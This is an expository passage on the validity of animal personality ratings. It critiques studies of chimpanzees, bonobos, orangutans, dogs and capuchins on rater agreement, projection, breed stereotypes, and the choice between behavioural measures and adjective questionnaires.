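Weiss and colleagues also checked the scores against ratings from 1973, when seven students and postdoctoral researchers had rated 24 of the same chimpanzees on a different questionnaire by choosing which of two emotions better described each animal. Of the 48 correlations between the old and new dimensions, nine were statistically significant and larger than 0.4, whereas chance alone would produce two or three significant results. For example, chimpanzees rated as trustful in 1973 were rated as more agreeable almost four decades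 later. Conscientiousness did not match any of the old ratings.

The 1973 raters judged one of the 24, a female called Passion, to be more aggressive, more distrustful and less timid than other females. From 1975 she and her daughter killed and ate at least four infants in their community. The 1973 raters look perceptive, although a single case could be a coincidence. Her later ratings are weaker evidence, because the field assistants who rated her in 2010 may well have known what she had done.

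### What the ratings predict

At Fundació Mona, Padrell and colleagues compared personality ratings with 11 years of observations, in which trained observers noted what each chimpanzee was doing every two minutes. Chimpanzees rated higher for Extraversion groomed others more (a correlation of 0.71) and played with them more (0.69). A dimension that combined anxiety, impulsiveness and aggression correlated with aggressive and submissive encounters (0.56). The researchers had also expected it to correlate with abnormal behaviour and with self-directed behaviour such as self-grooming, which they took as signs of anxiety, but it did not. These figures are rough because there were only 14 animals. Much of the behaviour took place before the ratings, so the raters may simply have remembered it.

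The same problem affects the work on rank at Gombe. Weiss, Feldblum and colleagues (2023), in *Personality traits, rank attainment, and siring success*, compared the ratings of 28 male chimpanzees with records from 1978 to 2015. Chimpanzees give pant-grunt calls only to those above them in rank, so the researchers treated each of 6,153 pant-grunts like the result of a chess game and calculated every male's daily rank with a version of the Elo rating system. Males with higher Dominance scores tended to rank higher. The article also describes a significant effect of Conscientiousness, with the highest scorers ranking lower, but its table of results gives a *p*-value of 0.658 for that effect, which is far from significant.

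The field assistants rated the males in 2010, after watching most of their careers, so this was not a forecast. The Dominance score also had only three items, and one was the word "dominant". Weiss and colleagues reply that no item mentions pant-grunts or winning fights. But an assistant who remembered a male at the top of the hierarchy would probably have given him a high score.

Their result on fatherhood is harder to explain by memory, because they identified fathers from DNA in droppings. They analysed 55 conceptions, each with typically 11 possible fathers, and allowed for each male's age, his rank at the time and his kinship with the mother. The odds of being the father rose with Dominance. The odds ratio was 2.59 per standard deviation (95% confidence interval 1.30 to 5.16), but this applies only near the average, because another term in the model reduces the benefit at higher scores.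 With both terms included, a male one standard deviation above average had about 1.9 times the odds of an average male, and the advantage was greatest at around 1.5 standard deviations. The assistants had seen who mated with whom, so they had some knowledge of the outcome, and the analysis covers only 22 males from one community.

The study of lifespan has a better design, since people rated the chimpanzees before the researchers tracked which of them died. In *Personality links with lifespan in chimpanzees*, Altschul, Hopkins and colleagues (2018) followed 538 captive animals in five countries for between 7 and 24 years, during which 187 died. Among the 216 males, each additional standard deviation of Agreeableness was associated with about a one-third lower risk of dying at any given age (hazard ratio 0.66, 95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.89). Adjusting the scores for age at rating made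 little difference (hazard ratio 0.61).

Agreeableness had no such association among the 322 females (1.12, interval 0.83 to 1.50). Females with higher Openness seemed to live longer (0.77), but this was no longer significant after the adjustment for age. Altschul and colleagues had predicted that all six dimensions would be related to lifespan, but the other four were not in either sex. Testing six dimensions in two sexes makes 12 tests, and if they were independent, chance alone would produce at least one significant result almost half the time. The finding for males is probably more than luck, because it was predicted and also appeared in a different kind of analysis, but it still needs to be tested in a new sample. Some males may have been bad-tempered because they were already ill.

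Conscientious people tend to live longer, but Altschul and colleagues found no such link in captive chimpanzees. They had said in advance that this result would suggest that conscientious people live longer because of habits such as exercise, since keepers look after a captive chimpanzee's health whatever its personality. Extraversion also did not predict longer life in these chimpanzees, although it had in an earlier study of captive gorillas.

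Ratings may also be related to how apes work on problems. Padrell and colleagues describe a 2017 study by Altschul and others in which chimpanzees rated higher on Conscientiousness took part in touchscreen tasks more often, performed better and were less likely to drop out. Their previous experience with the tasks may explain some of this. High Openness was also associated with more participation and better performance, while Dominance made little difference. At Fundació Mona, where 13 chimpanzees tried to get food out of puzzle boxes, no dimension predicted which animals took part, and the more successful ones scored lower on Extraversion and Dominance. The two studies used different questionnaires and tasks, so they do not directly contradict each other. The average success rate on the puzzle boxes was also 91 per cent, which left little room for differences between the animals.

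Genetic studies provide another kind of evidence by estimating heritability, the share of the variation between individuals that is due to genetic differences. In an analysis of 145 zoo chimpanzees, Weiss found good evidence of heritability only for Dominance, and a later analysis of 128 animals estimated the heritability of Dominance at about 60 per cent. None of the variation appeared to come from living in the same zoo. Since chimpanzees in the same zoo usually share raters, a local habit of scoring high or low should have appeared as an effect of zoo. Random rating errors would not follow family relationships either, though a keeper who knows that a chimpanzee's father was a bully may expect the same of the offspring.

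### Orangutans, bonobos and Japanese raters

Comparing species is one way to check whether raters are projecting human personality onto apes, and the questionnaire results do differ between species. Ratings of orangutans produced dimensions resembling Dominance, Extraversion, Neuroticism and Agreeableness, but the items for Openness and Conscientiousness combined into one dimension, which the researchers called Intellect.

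Bonobos are as closely related to us as chimpanzees are. Weiss, Staes and colleagues (2015), in *Personality in Bonobos*, obtained ratings of 154 bonobos, about 80 per cent of the captive population in Europe and the United States. They again found six dimensions and compared them with those of three groups of chimpanzees. Agreeableness, Openness, Conscientiousness and Assertiveness, which corresponds to Dominance in chimpanzees, matched well. Extraversion matched poorly, as did Attentiveness, which separates intelligent animals from clumsy, disorganized and distractible ones. They found no separate Neuroticism dimension, because "anxious", "timid" and "fearful" all belonged to the low end of Assertiveness.

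Weiss and colleagues suggest that the two species have diverged, perhaps because bonobos compete less. The difference could also reflect what people who work with bonobos expect of them. Ratings also depend heavily on the questionnaire's wording, and the German version contained a mistake. Its definition of "autistic" mentioned throwing stones where the English one mentioned rocking.

To compare American and Japanese raters of the same species, Weiss, Miho Inoue-Murayama and others collected ratings of 146 chimpanzees in Japanese zoos, research centres and a sanctuary, using a Japanese translation of the 54 items. Dominance, Extraversion, Conscientiousness and Agreeableness appeared again, while the evidence for Neuroticism and Openness was uncertain, as it had been in the comparison with the Congo sanctuary. The first four dimensions therefore do not depend on English words or on uniquely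 American ideas about personality.

This comparison is limited, however, because the raters, the language and the chimpanzees all differed between the two countries. Researchers can use it to check whether "fearful" and "timid" go together in both countries, but not whether an American and a Japanese keeper would give Mona the same score. Testing that would require people from both countries to get to know the same chimpanzees. As for a bias common to both countries, Weiss cites a separate analysis that found no sign of projection in ratings of chimpanzees and orangutans.

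### Which dimensions replicate

The dimensions found at Gombe were unstable, which could mean that wild chimpanzees differ from captive ones or that 24 items were too few. Weiss (2025) tested this in *Personality Structure in Wild Eastern Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes schweinfurthii)* by having seven people rate 40 wild chimpanzees at Budongo in Uganda on the full 54-item questionnaire. The ratings produced four dimensions: Dominance, Openness, a narrow form of Extraversion, and Disagreeableness (the reverse of Agreeableness). The longer questionnaire evidently helped, but Conscientiousness and Neuroticism were still missing, even though 12 of the 14 Conscientiousness items and all four Neuroticism items had passed the reliability check.

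| Apes rated | Dominance | Extraversion | Conscientiousness | Agreeableness | Neuroticism | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, American zoos (1997) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Chimpanzees, other zoos and Congo sanctuary | yes | yes | yes | yes | uncertain | uncertain |
| Chimpanzees, Japan | yes | yes | yes | yes | uncertain | uncertain |
| Chimpanzees, Gombe (24 items) | faint | faint | no | faint | no | faint |
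| Chimpanzees, Budongo | yes | narrow | no | yes | no | yes |
| Orangutans | yes | yes | merged with Openness | yes | yes | merged with Conscientiousness |
| Bonobos | yes | poor match | yes | yes | no | yes |

Dominance and Agreeableness are the best-supported dimensions, and the findings on fatherhood and lifespan involve them. Neuroticism has the weakest support among chimpanzees, perhaps because most of the words for fear fall under Dominance. Conscientiousness appears in captive chimpanzees but not in wild ones. Weiss suggests that keepers, who deal with the animals every day, may notice subtle differences that observers in a forest cannot see. The sample of forty animals may also be too small to reveal every dimension, or the populations may really differ. Keepers also spend much of the day trying to get chimpanzees to cooperate, so their ratings of "predictable" and "defiant" may partly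 describe how an animal behaves towards them, which a field assistant who only watches would have less reason to notice.

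## Testing the judges: dogs compared with humans, and tests for projection

Keepers who agree about a chimpanzee may still share a mistaken belief. Psychologists face the same problem with ratings of people, and they check those ratings against three criteria: internal consistency, consensus and correspondence. Pet dogs are useful for testing whether judgments of animals do worse on these criteria than judgments of people, because a friend of the family can rate both the dog and its owner in the same way.

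### Three criteria for accuracy

Internal consistency is agreement among one rater's answers to different items. Suppose owners rate their dogs on eight items meant to measure how energetic a dog is. If the items measure one thing, a dog that scores high on one should score high on the others. The usual measure, Cronbach's alpha, can be calculated with the formula for averaging several raters, where *k* is now the number of items and *r* the average correlation between them. Eight items that correlate at 0.38 on average have an alpha of 0.83.

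An owner's answers can be consistent but wrong. If the owner of a dog called Bess decided on the first day that Bess was lively, and answers all eight items from that impression, the answers will agree with one another whatever Bess is like.

Consensus is another name for interrater reliability, which ape researchers measure with the intraclass correlation. Measuring it can reveal an impression that only one rater has, but not one that a family friend shares with the owner after hearing the owner's stories about Bess.

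Correspondence is agreement between the ratings and something outside them, usually behaviour. It can expose a mistake that all the raters make, unless the outside measure contains the same mistake. However, low correspondence is not always the raters' fault. Uher and Asendorpf (2008), in *Personality assessment in the Great Apes*, draw on the psychologist David Funder's account of accurate judgment. The subject has to do something that shows the trait, and the rater has to be in a position to see it, notice it and interpret it correctly. If a sore paw keeps Bess from showing the trait on the day of the test, her owner's rating will look less accurate than it is.

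### 78 dogs and their owners

Gosling, Virginia Kwan and Oliver John applied all three criteria in *A Dog's Got Personality* (2003). They recruited 78 dogs and their owners at a dog park, according to the University of Texas at Austin, where Gosling worked. Each owner and a second person who knew both owner and dog filled in parallel questionnaires about the dog and the owner. The dog ratings covered energy, affection, emotional reactivity and intelligence. Strangers then watched the dogs in a field test at a dog park and rated their behavior.

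| Criterion | Dogs | People | Source of the human figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal consistency (mean) | 0.83 | 0.82 | Owners' ratings of themselves |
| Consensus | 0.62 | 0.55 | Owners' self-ratings compared with the second person's ratings of them |
| Correspondence | 0.27 | 0.22 | A separate study of people |

Gosling, Kwan and John concluded that people had judged the dogs as accurately as they judged humans. The dog figures are all slightly higher, but the differences are too small to mean much. With 78 dogs, a correlation of 0.62 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.46 to 0.74, which includes the human figure of 0.55.

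The consensus figure for dogs also measures agreement between two outsiders, while the figure for people measures agreement between an outsider and the subject, who knows about worries that a friend never sees and may want to make a good impression. This could lower agreement about people for reasons unrelated to how easy they are to judge. Two friends rating the same owner would have made a fairer comparison.

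The correspondence figure, the most important of the three, is low. A correlation of 0.27 accounts for only about 7 per cent of the variation and falls below the 0.30 that Mischel used to argue against human traits. Gosling's phrase in the university's announcement, "impressive levels of accuracy", fits the consensus figure better than this one.

But a single session in a park is a small sample of a dog's behaviour, which limits how well any rating could predict it. The expected correlation between two imperfect measures is at most the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If one owner's rating has a reliability of 0.62, and behaviour in one session had a reliability of 0.3, the ceiling would be √(0.62 × 0.3), or 0.43. The 0.3 is a guess, and measuring it would require testing the same dogs again on other days. If it is roughly right, the owners knew a good deal more about their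 dogs than a correlation of 0.27 suggests.

This figure is hard to compare with the human figure of 0.22, which came from another study with different people in different situations. Judging people from a short conversation, for example, might be harder or easier than judging dogs in a park. The evidence that dogs and people are equally easy to judge is therefore stronger for consistency and consensus than for correspondence.

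The outside measure was also a rating, made by strangers. They had not heard the owners' stories about the dogs, so they could not have copied the owners' opinions, but they may have shared the owners' ideas about what a wagging tail means or what terriers are like. A count of the seconds each dog spent near a stranger would have been more independent.

Using similar questionnaires for both species made the comparison possible, but the questionnaires described dogs in terms developed for people. In Big Think's *The Philosophical Dog*, Gosling conceded that "there certainly is anthropomorphism that goes on", and recalled using human instruments in an early animal study because none had been made for animals. High agreement on such a questionnaire does not show that it covers the traits that matter most in dogs.

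### Judging dogs from photographs

Beliefs about breeds could produce both consensus and correspondence. *Veterinary education and experience shape beliefs about dog breeds. Part 2*, a study of trust in different breeds, describes breed stereotypes as pervasive, even though numerous studies have found that behaviour varies more within breeds than between them. If an owner and a stranger in the park both call a Labrador affectionate because Labradors are supposed to be, their ratings will match even if neither has learned anything about that dog.

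Gosling, Kwan and John tested for this by showing photographs of the dogs to another group of judges. Since these judges had only a picture to go on, their ratings could reflect only breed and appearance. The partial correlation then estimates how strongly owners and strangers would agree about dogs that looked equally energetic or affectionate in their photographs. If *r*₁ is the correlation between owners and strangers, *r*₂ between owners and photograph judges, and *r*₃ between strangers and photograph judges, it is

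(*r*₁ − *r*₂*r*₃) / √((1 − *r*₂²)(1 − *r*₃²)).

If appearance alone connected the owners' ratings with the strangers', *r*₁ would equal *r*₂*r*₃ and the partial correlation would be zero. For appearance alone to produce a correlation of 0.27, the photograph ratings would have to correlate at about 0.52 with both the owners' and the strangers' ratings. Controlling for the photograph ratings reduced the correlation only from 0.27 to 0.26, so almost all of the agreement between owners and strangers came from something the photograph judges had not picked up, most likely the dogs' behaviour.

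This control is imperfect. An owner may know that a shaggy mongrel is half border collie and tell people so, while the photograph judges see only a shaggy mongrel. Some of the stereotype would then remain in the 0.26. But where breeds do differ in behaviour, the control removes some real accuracy along with the stereotype.

### Owners who see themselves in their dogs

Owners' personalities may also bias their ratings. If anxious people tend to think that those around them are anxious, they may rate their dogs as anxious too. One test is to correlate owners' self-ratings with their ratings of their dogs, but the result is hard to interpret without a comparison, because people also assume that other people are like themselves.

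Kwan, Gosling and John (2008), in *Anthropomorphism as a special case of social perception*, compared ratings of dogs and humans in two studies using the social relations model. The model divides a rating into three parts: the rater's general tendency to see others in a certain way (a man who finds everyone friendly, for example), the subject's tendency to make the same impression on everyone (a dog that everyone finds friendly), and whatever is particular to that rater's view of that subject.

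Kwan and colleagues found that people projected their views of themselves and of others onto dogs no more strongly than onto other humans. They also found that stereotypes based on appearance affect how people see dogs. Kwan went slightly further in the Association for Psychological Science's *Our Beastly Selves*, writing that projection "seems to be a greater problem in judgments of humans".

Kwan and colleagues found that projection was no stronger in owners' ratings of dogs than in friends' ratings of people. This does not mean that there was no projection, though later researchers have sometimes cited the work as if it did. For example, Quintavalle Pastorino, Preziosi and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative Personality Traits Assessment of Three Species of Communally Housed Captive Penguins*, write that Kwan and colleagues found that raters "were not projecting their characteristics onto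 their pet dogs". The original result is enough to answer a critic who trusts friends' ratings of people but rejects owners' ratings of dogs because of projection, though not a critic who distrusts both.

Other research does find that owners describe their pets as similar to themselves. *Development of the "Highly Sensitive Dog" questionnaire* cites earlier work in which people who scored high on neuroticism were more likely to rate their dogs as nervous and anxious, while extraverts were more likely to rate theirs as energetic and sociable. In *The effect of similarity between owner's values and their perceptions*, 684 dog owners and 438 cat owners answered survey questions about ten of their own values and the same ten values in their pets. The two sets of answers correlated at 0.43 for the average dog owner and 0.38 for the average cat owner.

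Those averages probably exaggerate the projection. If most people rank kindness above power, and think that most dogs do too, each owner's ranking will resemble the ranking they give their dog, even if no owner has projected anything personal. A better test is whether owners who value power more than other owners also see more of it in their dogs. For dogs, the correlations for single values were much lower, from 0.05 for universalism to 0.35 for power.

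Even a correlation of this second kind could reflect a real resemblance. Energetic people may choose energetic dogs, and owners also shape their dogs' behaviour. The dog questionnaire article cites a study in which owners high in neuroticism or openness gave more commands, and extraverts gave more praise. To separate real resemblance from projection, researchers need someone other than the owner to assess the dog. If a calm friend also finds Bess anxious, the owner's own anxiety is probably not the only reason for the owner's rating.

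Owners may also rate their own dogs too generously. *Search Dog Handlers Show Positive Bias When Scoring Their Own Dog's Performance* compared handlers' scores for their own dogs with another handler's scores for the same dogs, and found that handlers favoured their own. Across 120 pairs of scores, agreement was 0.539 for how well the dog was under control but only 0.025 for its confidence, so average agreement can look respectable even when raters hardly agree on some traits. If every owner were equally generous, the consensus correlation would not change, but it falls when some owners are more generous than others.

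### Separating differences between apes from differences between raters

Researchers who study apes also worry that raters' beliefs could distort the personality dimensions, not just the scores. Raters who assume that curious orangutans must also be playful (an implicit personality theory) may give a curious orangutan a high score for playfulness without having seen it play. Factor analysis would then put the two items on one dimension, which would reflect the raters' beliefs about orangutans. If all the raters share the theory, their ratings will also agree more.

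Weiss, Inoue-Murayama and colleagues (2012), in *All too human?*, developed a way to test for projection using ratings of chimpanzees and orangutans. A news report on the work, *New research suggests apes have human-like personalities* (2012), gives the number of raters as 230, each scoring 40 or 50 items from 1 to 7. Each score belongs to a particular rater, ape and item, so researchers can remove the differences between raters and see what remains, then return to the original scores and remove the differences between apes instead.

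Here are invented scores on the item "curious". Keeper A's average is 3 and Keeper B's is 5.

| Chimpanzee | Original scores (A, B) | After subtracting each keeper's average (A, B) | After subtracting each chimpanzee's average (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mona | 2, 4 | −1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| Kip | 3, 6 | 0, +1 | −1.5, +1.5 |
| Otto | 4, 5 | +1, 0 | −0.5, +0.5 |

The third column removes Keeper B's tendency to give higher ratings, so its numbers describe how each chimpanzee compares with the others that the same keeper rated. Both keepers put Mona lowest. The last column also removes the differences between the chimpanzees, leaving only the differences between the keepers. Keeper B sees more curiosity than Keeper A does, especially in Kip.

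Doing this separately for every item removes both a rater's general tendency to give high or low scores and any tendency that applies only to certain items, which statisticians call a rater-by-item interaction. For example, a keeper might find all apes curious without finding them all aggressive. The second procedure removes the corresponding averages and interactions for the apes.

Weiss and colleagues then looked for dimensions in each set of remaining scores. They found the same dimensions as in earlier research when they removed the differences between raters, but a different set when they removed the differences between apes. The familiar dimensions therefore describe differences that the same rater sees between apes, rather than differences between raters judging the same ape.

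Their third analysis, a multilevel factor analysis, handled both kinds of difference together. They looked for dimensions only in the differences between apes and let the differences between raters correlate in any pattern, so the raters' habits did not have to fit the dimensions. The resulting dimensions were again similar to the published ones.

The news report suggested that this "may have settled the issue once and for all". Weiss and colleagues concluded that genetic and evolutionary relatedness best explains the similarities between human and ape personality. These analyses can't establish that conclusion, because they separate two sources of variation in questionnaires and contain no information about genes or ancestry.

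### A theory that every rater shares

Subtracting each rater's average can't remove the effect of a belief that all the raters share if it raises some apes' scores and lowers others'. Suppose neither keeper has ever seen Mona play, but both have noticed that she seldom explores, and both believe that incurious apes are not playful. They will give her low scores on both items, and give Otto, who explores a lot, high scores on both. The gap in playfulness scores looks like a difference between Mona and Otto, although the keepers have only inferred it. Neither the first analysis nor the third would remove that gap.

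The second analysis can sometimes detect such a theory, because keepers never form exactly the same impression. If Keeper A saw Mona on an unusually good day, he will rate her as a little too curious, and if he infers playfulness from curiosity, he will also rate her as a little too playful. Curiosity and playfulness would then rise and fall together in the keepers' disagreements about Mona. A theory strong enough to create the ape dimensions should therefore produce similar dimensions in the disagreements between raters, but Weiss and colleagues found different ones there. This is good evidence against a shared theory, though not conclusive, because the leftover scores also contain each rater's habits in using the scale, which could hide a weaker pattern.

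The method fails when the raters all start from a fact they agree on. Everyone at the zoo can see that Mona is small. If they all believe that small chimpanzees are timid, dependent and gentle, they will give her similarly high scores on all three items. The second analysis will then have no disagreement to detect, and the three items will form a dimension. Rank is a more serious example. Keepers usually know which male ranks highest, and a shared belief about what top males are like could contribute to the Dominance dimension without showing up in any of the three analyses.

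In people, dominance appears only as narrower traits within the Big Five, so keepers could not simply have copied Dominance from their ideas about people. But *Dominance in Human Personality Space and in Hominoid Phylogeny* warns that this difference between humans and other primates may come from the wording of the items.

Training would not remove a theory the raters share if it taught them all the same mistake. *Personality trait structures across three species of Macaca* accepts that raters "might inadvertently introduce cultural framings or biases" and expects standardized training to reduce the problem. One trainer taught the raters at all the study's sites, which should make them interpret the items the same way but could also pass on the trainer's assumptions about macaques.

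Researchers of human personality have more data for testing whether traits cluster only because of raters' folk theories. Weiss explains that they used twins' self-ratings, and people's self-ratings together with ratings by their spouses, to show that shared genetic influences are also a cause. Primate researchers can only compare related species. One study of macaques found that the grouping of traits related to aggression and social competence depended on how despotic or tolerant the species was, but experienced raters may know which species are despotic, and this could influence their ratings.

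Evidence that raters could not have seen is harder to explain away. In their article on the males of Gombe, Weiss and colleagues cite a finding that chimpanzees rated higher on Dominance and Conscientiousness had a higher percentage of grey matter in the subgenual cingulate cortex, a region of the brain. Yet this finding supports the scores more than it supports the dimensions. If keepers had observed only curiosity and guessed playfulness from it, the average of the two items would still predict anything that curiosity predicts.

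To test whether curiosity and playfulness really go together, one observer could count how often each ape approaches new objects while another, who has not seen those counts, records how often it plays. Neither observer could then infer one trait from the other. Weiss reports that dimensions found in the recorded behaviour of Hanuman langurs, crested macaques and bonobos resemble those expected from ratings. But Uher and Visalberghi found numerous biases when they compared ratings with observations in *Observations versus assessments of personality* (2016).

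## Traits built from recorded behaviour, and traits borrowed from human questionnaires

Keepers can rate an animal only on the items a researcher gives them, so a questionnaire can miss a trait even if every rating is accurate. For example, Stevenson-Hinde's adjective list for rhesus macaques yielded three dimensions (confident, excitable and sociable). Later researchers also found these in stump-tailed macaques, pig-tailed macaques and chimpanzees, which suggested that many primates share them. But King and Figueredo's questionnaire yielded six dimensions in chimpanzees, and these covered all of the older three. Uher and Asendorpf attribute the difference to the older list, whose range of items was too narrow to reveal the other dimensions.

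### Why a missing item means a missing dimension

Factor analysis starts from the correlations between items. Suppose chimpanzees differ greatly in how much trouble they take to get food, and this is unrelated to how bold or sociable they are. If no item mentions food, the correlations will not reflect the difference, and no method of analysis can recover it.

Adding the single item "gluttonous" would not help much. One item gives no way to tell an animal's position on a dimension from the remainder specific to that item. A second item, "greedy", adds one correlation, but a correlation of 0.56 could come from loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 or from many other pairs. With a third item there are three correlations, and the loading of the first item is

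√(*r*₁₂ × *r*₁₃ / *r*₂₃).

If the correlations are 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42, this gives 0.8. A researcher who includes ten words for confidence and one for appetite makes it very likely that confidence will emerge as a dimension and appetite will not.

Two species can appear to differ in personality because a questionnaire used for one of them left out a trait. In *Divergent Personality Structures of Brown and White-Faced Capuchins*, Robinson, Morton and colleagues compared ratings of 83 brown capuchin monkeys on the 54-item Hominoid Personality Questionnaire with ratings of the same monkeys on a shorter list of paired opposites such as "creative" and "unimaginative". The long questionnaire had yielded a dimension called Attentiveness, which concerns focus and persistence. Attentiveness correlated only weakly with the four dimensions from the short list (−0.19 to 0.12). Earlier researchers had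 found no such dimension in white-faced capuchins, but they had used only the short list.

Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that the short list may contain too few relevant items. They also suggest that brown capuchins evolved better attention because they use tools to reach high-protein food. They conclude in their abstract that traits related to focus and attention diverged between the two species. That conclusion is too strong, because a questionnaire that misses Attentiveness in brown capuchins would probably miss it in white-faced capuchins too.

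Psychologists who study people start from everyday words because people deal with one another constantly and have probably coined words for the differences that matter most to them. Few people have ever needed to tell one orangutan from another. Wild orangutans rarely form groups and live in swampy forests where food is scarce, so they may differ in ways that matter to orangutans but for which no human language has a word. The staff at Yerkes did need words for individual chimpanzees, but mainly for traits that affected the staff's own safety. Human questionnaires may also miss differences that matter in language models, which is one reason to write questionnaires specifically for them.

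### From a catalogue of behaviour to a list of traits

The psychologist Jana Uher proposed starting from what the animals do, a method now called the behavioural repertoire approach. The researcher first reads what biologists have written about the species, preferably in work unrelated to personality. From this, the researcher lists the behaviours that members of the species generally show, much like an ethogram (a catalogue of a species' behaviour), and the situations they typically meet.

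The next step is to pair behaviours with situations. When a chimpanzee encounters an unfamiliar object, such as the crate in Mona's enclosure, noticing it quickly suggests vigilance, approaching and examining it suggests curiosity, and screaming or running away suggests anxiousness. Playing with the crate suggests playfulness, scratching with excitement suggests arousability, and smashing it suggests aggressiveness. Counting Mona's retreats would measure only anxiousness.

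At this stage the traits are only candidates. The researcher merges the narrowest ones, for example by combining arousability in social and non-social situations, and chooses several behaviours that should reveal each trait. The researcher then measures these behaviours in many individuals, repeats the measurements later, and keeps the candidates on which individuals differ and rank in roughly the same order each time. If every chimpanzee examines new objects equally eagerly, curiosity is characteristic of chimpanzees but is not a personality trait among them. Uher also avoids assuming that traits are opposites. An ape that scores low on curiosity may be anxious or merely uninterested, and the researcher needs data to determine which traits are opposite ends of one dimension.

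Researchers who build traits from recorded behaviour still use some everyday words to name them. Uher, Addessi and Visalberghi (2013), in *Contextualised behavioural measurements of personality differences obtained in behavioural tests*, prefer "food orientation" to "gluttonousness" because everyday words have implicit meanings that vary between cultures. But "curiosity" and "playfulness" are everyday words too, and it takes human judgment to decide that scratching is a sign of arousal. Building traits from behaviour is most useful for deciding what to measure, because a researcher who works through the whole behavioural repertoire has to consider feeding and sex, which someone adapting a human questionnaire could easily overlook.

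### Twenty apes in Leipzig

Uher, Asendorpf and Call (2008), in *Personality in the behaviour of great apes*, tried the approach on 20 apes at Leipzig Zoo, five each of bonobos, chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans. The biological literature described similar behaviours and situations for the four species, so one list of 19 candidate traits served for all of them. The researchers designed 14 tests, which 16 of the apes took, and observed all 20 in two group situations, shortly before the afternoon feeding and after it. This gave them 76 behavioural measures. They repeated the whole programme after a break of about two weeks and finished within 50 days.

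To measure food orientation, the researchers baited a transparent box with different foods in turn, including a piece of banana, a single raisin and some monkey pellets. The box took the same effort to open each time, so an ape that reached quickly even for the dull items scored high. To measure persistence, they gave each ape 20 buttons of a kind that had previously given rewards, and timed how long it kept pressing them when no reward came. To measure anxiousness, the experimenter walked in wearing a rubber mask of an elderly man, a wig and large yellow boots, and offered the ape 20 grapes one by one. A long delay before taking the first grape counted as a sign of anxiety.

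The two rounds correlated at 0.77 on average across the 19 traits. The figure was 0.97 for friendliness to youngsters, 0.89 for vigilance, 0.87 for anxiousness and 0.83 for food orientation, but only 0.29 for impulsiveness and 0.25 for sexual activity. With so few apes, we can't distinguish the last two correlations from zero, so on a strict reading these two candidate traits failed. Uher and colleagues suspect that the apes learned what to expect from the tests of impulsiveness and became less frustrated.

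Part of this stability may reflect differences between species, because the correlations combine all four species. If orangutans sit apart more than bonobos do in both rounds, gregariousness will look stable even if all the orangutans are equally solitary. Five animals per species are too few to reliably separate differences between species from differences between individuals within a species.

Different measures of the same trait agreed much less well. The researchers measured aggressiveness in four situations, and the average correlation between them within the first round was only 0.25. Some apes were relatively aggressive towards keepers but not towards the masked stranger, while others showed the reverse. The two measures of persistence, pressing the dead buttons and working at puzzle boxes in the enclosure, correlated at −0.30. Across eight traits, the average correlation between situations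 was 0.19, although each ape's pattern across situations was fairly steady from one round to the next (0.69).

Uher and colleagues regard these steady patterns as part of an ape's personality and compare them with similar findings in people. An ape that consistently threatens keepers but ignores strangers does differ from its companions in a lasting way. In their later article on capuchins, Uher and colleagues add that behavioural data need not meet psychologists' standards of internal consistency for questionnaires. This is reasonable, but then it is unclear why pressing dead buttons and working at puzzle boxes should count as one trait. If a negative correlation between the two can't count against grouping them, the grouping depends entirely on the researcher's opinion that both require persistence.

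### Records, descriptions and adjectives

To compare three ways of measuring 17 of the traits, Uher and Asendorpf had ten keepers rate the same 20 apes, with four or five keepers rating each ape. The keepers answered 34 items describing behaviour in a particular situation, such as often touching new objects at great length, and 17 single-adjective items, such as "very curious". Keepers and observers did not know each other's scores.

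| Methods compared | Mean correlation across 17 traits |
|---|---|
| Behaviour-descriptive ratings and adjective ratings | 0.71 |
| Behaviour-descriptive ratings and recorded behaviour | 0.56 |
| Adjective ratings and recorded behaviour | 0.35 |

The adjective ratings matched the other ratings better than they matched the apes' behaviour. Apes that keepers called friendly to other apes did not groom or sit in contact with them more often (−0.06), although keepers' answers to questions about grooming and contact were fairly accurate (0.63). Keepers used "excitable" more narrowly than the researchers expected. It was related to signs of arousal when something strange happened (0.42), but hardly at all to arousal before feeding (0.07).

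The comparison favours the behavioural items, because the researchers wrote them to match the behaviours they planned to record. Most traits also had two behavioural items to average but only one adjective. Uher and Asendorpf accept that an adjective may summarise behaviour across a wider range of situations than any set of tests, and so may predict things their study did not measure. They conclude that adjectives can be useful for apes if researchers choose them carefully and check each one against behaviour.

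The keepers also agreed more about traits that are easier to see at the centre. The correlation between agreement and visibility was 0.63 for the adjectives and 0.67 for the behavioural items. This suggests that the keepers had watched the apes and were not just repeating what they had heard from each other. Crawford's raters had shown nearly the opposite pattern, agreeing least about directly observable behaviour.

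Uher and Asendorpf name food orientation and sexual activity as traits that current models of personality do not cover. The evidence for food orientation is good, because the trait was stable and correlated with both the behavioural items (0.69) and the adjective "gluttonous" (0.54). The evidence for sexual activity is much weaker. The recorded behaviour had a reliability of only 0.40 over the two rounds combined, so even perfect ratings should correlate with it at no more than √0.40, or 0.63. The correlation with the behavioural items was 0.62, so either the true reliability was higher than 0.40 or the match was partly luck.

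### Bias in ratings of capuchins

Uher and Visalberghi made a similar comparison with capuchins. They asked 49 people at nine institutions in the United States, Britain, Japan and Italy to rate 150 monkeys. The candidate traits came from a review of 68 publications on capuchin behaviour, and the researchers measured 20 of these traits with 146 behavioural measures in 15 tests and two group situations. But they measured behaviour only at a primate centre in Rome, so they compared ratings with behaviour for fewer than 30 monkeys.

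Ratings on the behaviour-descriptive items and on the adjectives correlated with each other at 0.73 on average, but with recorded behaviour at only 0.39 and 0.38 respectively. The behavioural items did not have the advantage they had in Leipzig. Correlations with behaviour again varied widely between traits. Ratings of aggressiveness towards other capuchins matched behaviour closely (0.77 and 0.81), and ratings of curiosity and playfulness matched it fairly well. Correlations for competitiveness, vigilance and physical activity were all close to zero.

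The evidence of bias comes from comparing males with females. The figures below are the average male score minus the average female score, in standard deviations.

| Trait | Recorded behaviour | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressiveness to other capuchins | 1.69 | 1.06 to 1.29 |
| Dominance | 1.68 | 0.42 to 0.90 |
| Anxiousness | 0.48 | −1.33 to −1.29 |

The raters saw sex differences in 12 of the 20 traits. They judged males to be more competitive, curious, persistent and interested in food, and much less anxious. The behavioural measures showed clear sex differences only in aggressiveness and dominance. Younger capuchins behaved much more impulsively than older ones, but the raters did not score them as more impulsive.

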